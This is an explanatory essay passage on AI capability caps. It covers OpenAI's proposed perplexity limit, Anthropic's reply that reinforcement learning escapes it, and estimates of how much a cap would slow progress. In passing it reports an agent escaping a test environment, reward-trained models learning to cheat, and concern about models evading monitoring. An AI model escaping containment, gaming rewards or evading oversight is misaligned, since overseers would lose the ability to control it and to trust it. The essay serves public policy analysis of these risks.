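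A system that could only diagnose diseases couldn't design its successor, so Good's argument wouldn't apply to it. But Microsoft's engineers could still use other AI to design a better diagnostic system. Suleyman also hoped AI would help produce cheap clean energy, which would take research in physics, chemistry and engineering. A system good enough at all three would have many of the skills needed for AI research.

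### Would companies keep to such limits?

Competition gives companies some reasons to build limited systems. A narrow system can be cheaper to run and easier to test, and a hospital has no use for a diagnostic tool that can also trade shares. Drexler argues that it also gives leaders little incentive to hand over their most important decisions. They can take AI's advice and still choose for themselves, since saving a few seconds rarely matters for such decisions.

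Customer demand also favours general agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that customers would want AI to act as well as advise, because people are slow. Some customers will pay for a person to approve each step, but others will choose the faster product.

Training one model with many skills is also cheaper than training many models with one skill each, at least when the same training improves most skills together. Companies therefore often sell narrow products that run on a general model. Instructions and permissions limit what such a product does, and the developer, or a thief who stole the model, could remove those limits much more easily than teach a narrow model new skills.

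AI companies have more reason to ignore a limit in AI research than in other work, because they use the research themselves. A company that kept AI out of its research would fall behind one that didn't, and might lose the investors who pay for its chips. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". A limit that puts a company at such a disadvantage is unlikely to last unless its rivals accept it too.

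### A cap measured in perplexity

OpenAI has since proposed an agreement of this sort, with a limit on height where Drexler and Suleyman limit breadth. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, suggested that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, known as pretraining. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its loss over *N* tokens is

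loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing the result of a fair coin toss. OpenAI measures it on internal computer code that it keeps out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the losses, from which we can work out the perplexity and the typical probability (the geometric average) that a model gives to the correct token.

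| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Further transformative abilities expected | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they understand their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that this would require better ways to monitor models than reading the reasoning they write down. Companies would also check one another's safety claims. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

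On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, presented the idea as a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would let the limit rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

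Perplexity is an awkward measure for setting a limit relative to human ability. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people at predicting the next token and found them worse than even quite small language models. Language models passed people on this measure years before they could do most jobs, so no perplexity score corresponds to human ability at work.

The steps on the scale are also hard to interpret. Between GPT-3.5 and the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose only from 37 to 47 per cent. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Companies would therefore have to choose a limit without knowing what a model just below it could do.

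A limit that rises with human abilities depends on which humans are measured. If people using AI count, each better model makes people more capable and so justifies a higher limit for the next model, which means the limit would never stop anyone. To avoid this, the limit would have to be based on what people can do without the newest AI, or on how well they can still understand and control what the AI does.

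### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that a limit on loss has serious drawbacks. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions.

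OpenAI's older models show how much this matters. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for the models' loss and their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general ability.

| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also rose, from 130 to 140, while their loss hardly changed.

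Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI made little progress in pretraining in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. A cap at GPT-4's loss would have prevented almost none of this progress. A cap today would probably have more effect, because OpenAI's loss has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3.

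A company could also make its loss look worse without making its model less useful. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Inspectors would notice a trick this crude but might miss a subtler one. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can directly compare scores between companies.

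Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards even more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model trained with rewards can learn to cheat if cheating earns them. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Pretraining lowers a model's perplexity without rewarding it for achieving goals, though lower perplexity doesn't make a model safe either.

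### How much would a cap slow progress?

Vladimir Ivanov's analysis, published on 30 November, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. The effect of the release date shows how much models improve when loss stays the same.

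Scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. This partly answers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that OpenAI's curve may reflect a growing emphasis on code in training.

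If these rates held under a cap, models would gain about 28 points in four years instead of 53. Roughly halving the speed of progress could give people time to improve safeguards, but abilities would keep rising.

Even this may overstate what a cap can do. Ivanov's models come from companies that were also free to improve pretraining, whereas companies under a cap would put all their effort into everything else. OpenAI released o3 less than a year after GPT-4o. If Anthropic's index uses roughly the same units as Epoch's, OpenAI gained 22 points in that time at the same loss, more than three times Ivanov's yearly rate. Much of this gain came from reasoning models, and nobody knows whether another such jump is possible. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could spend the time under a cap finding better ways of training to use once it was lifted.

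Kaplan would keep measuring loss, but he also wants to track the abilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. These measures are closer to the abilities that would matter in a takeover, but they are less precise than loss. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

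Another approach is to limit the computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which work counts. They leave room for safety research but treat doubtful cases as capabilities work, so that companies can't escape the limit by renaming their projects. Such a limit would cover reinforcement learning and experiments as well as pretraining. Inspectors would need to know what a company's chips were doing all year, since checking only its largest training runs could miss models as small as Anthropic's. If better software kept doubling what each chip could do, the limit would have to keep falling just to keep AI at the same level of ability.
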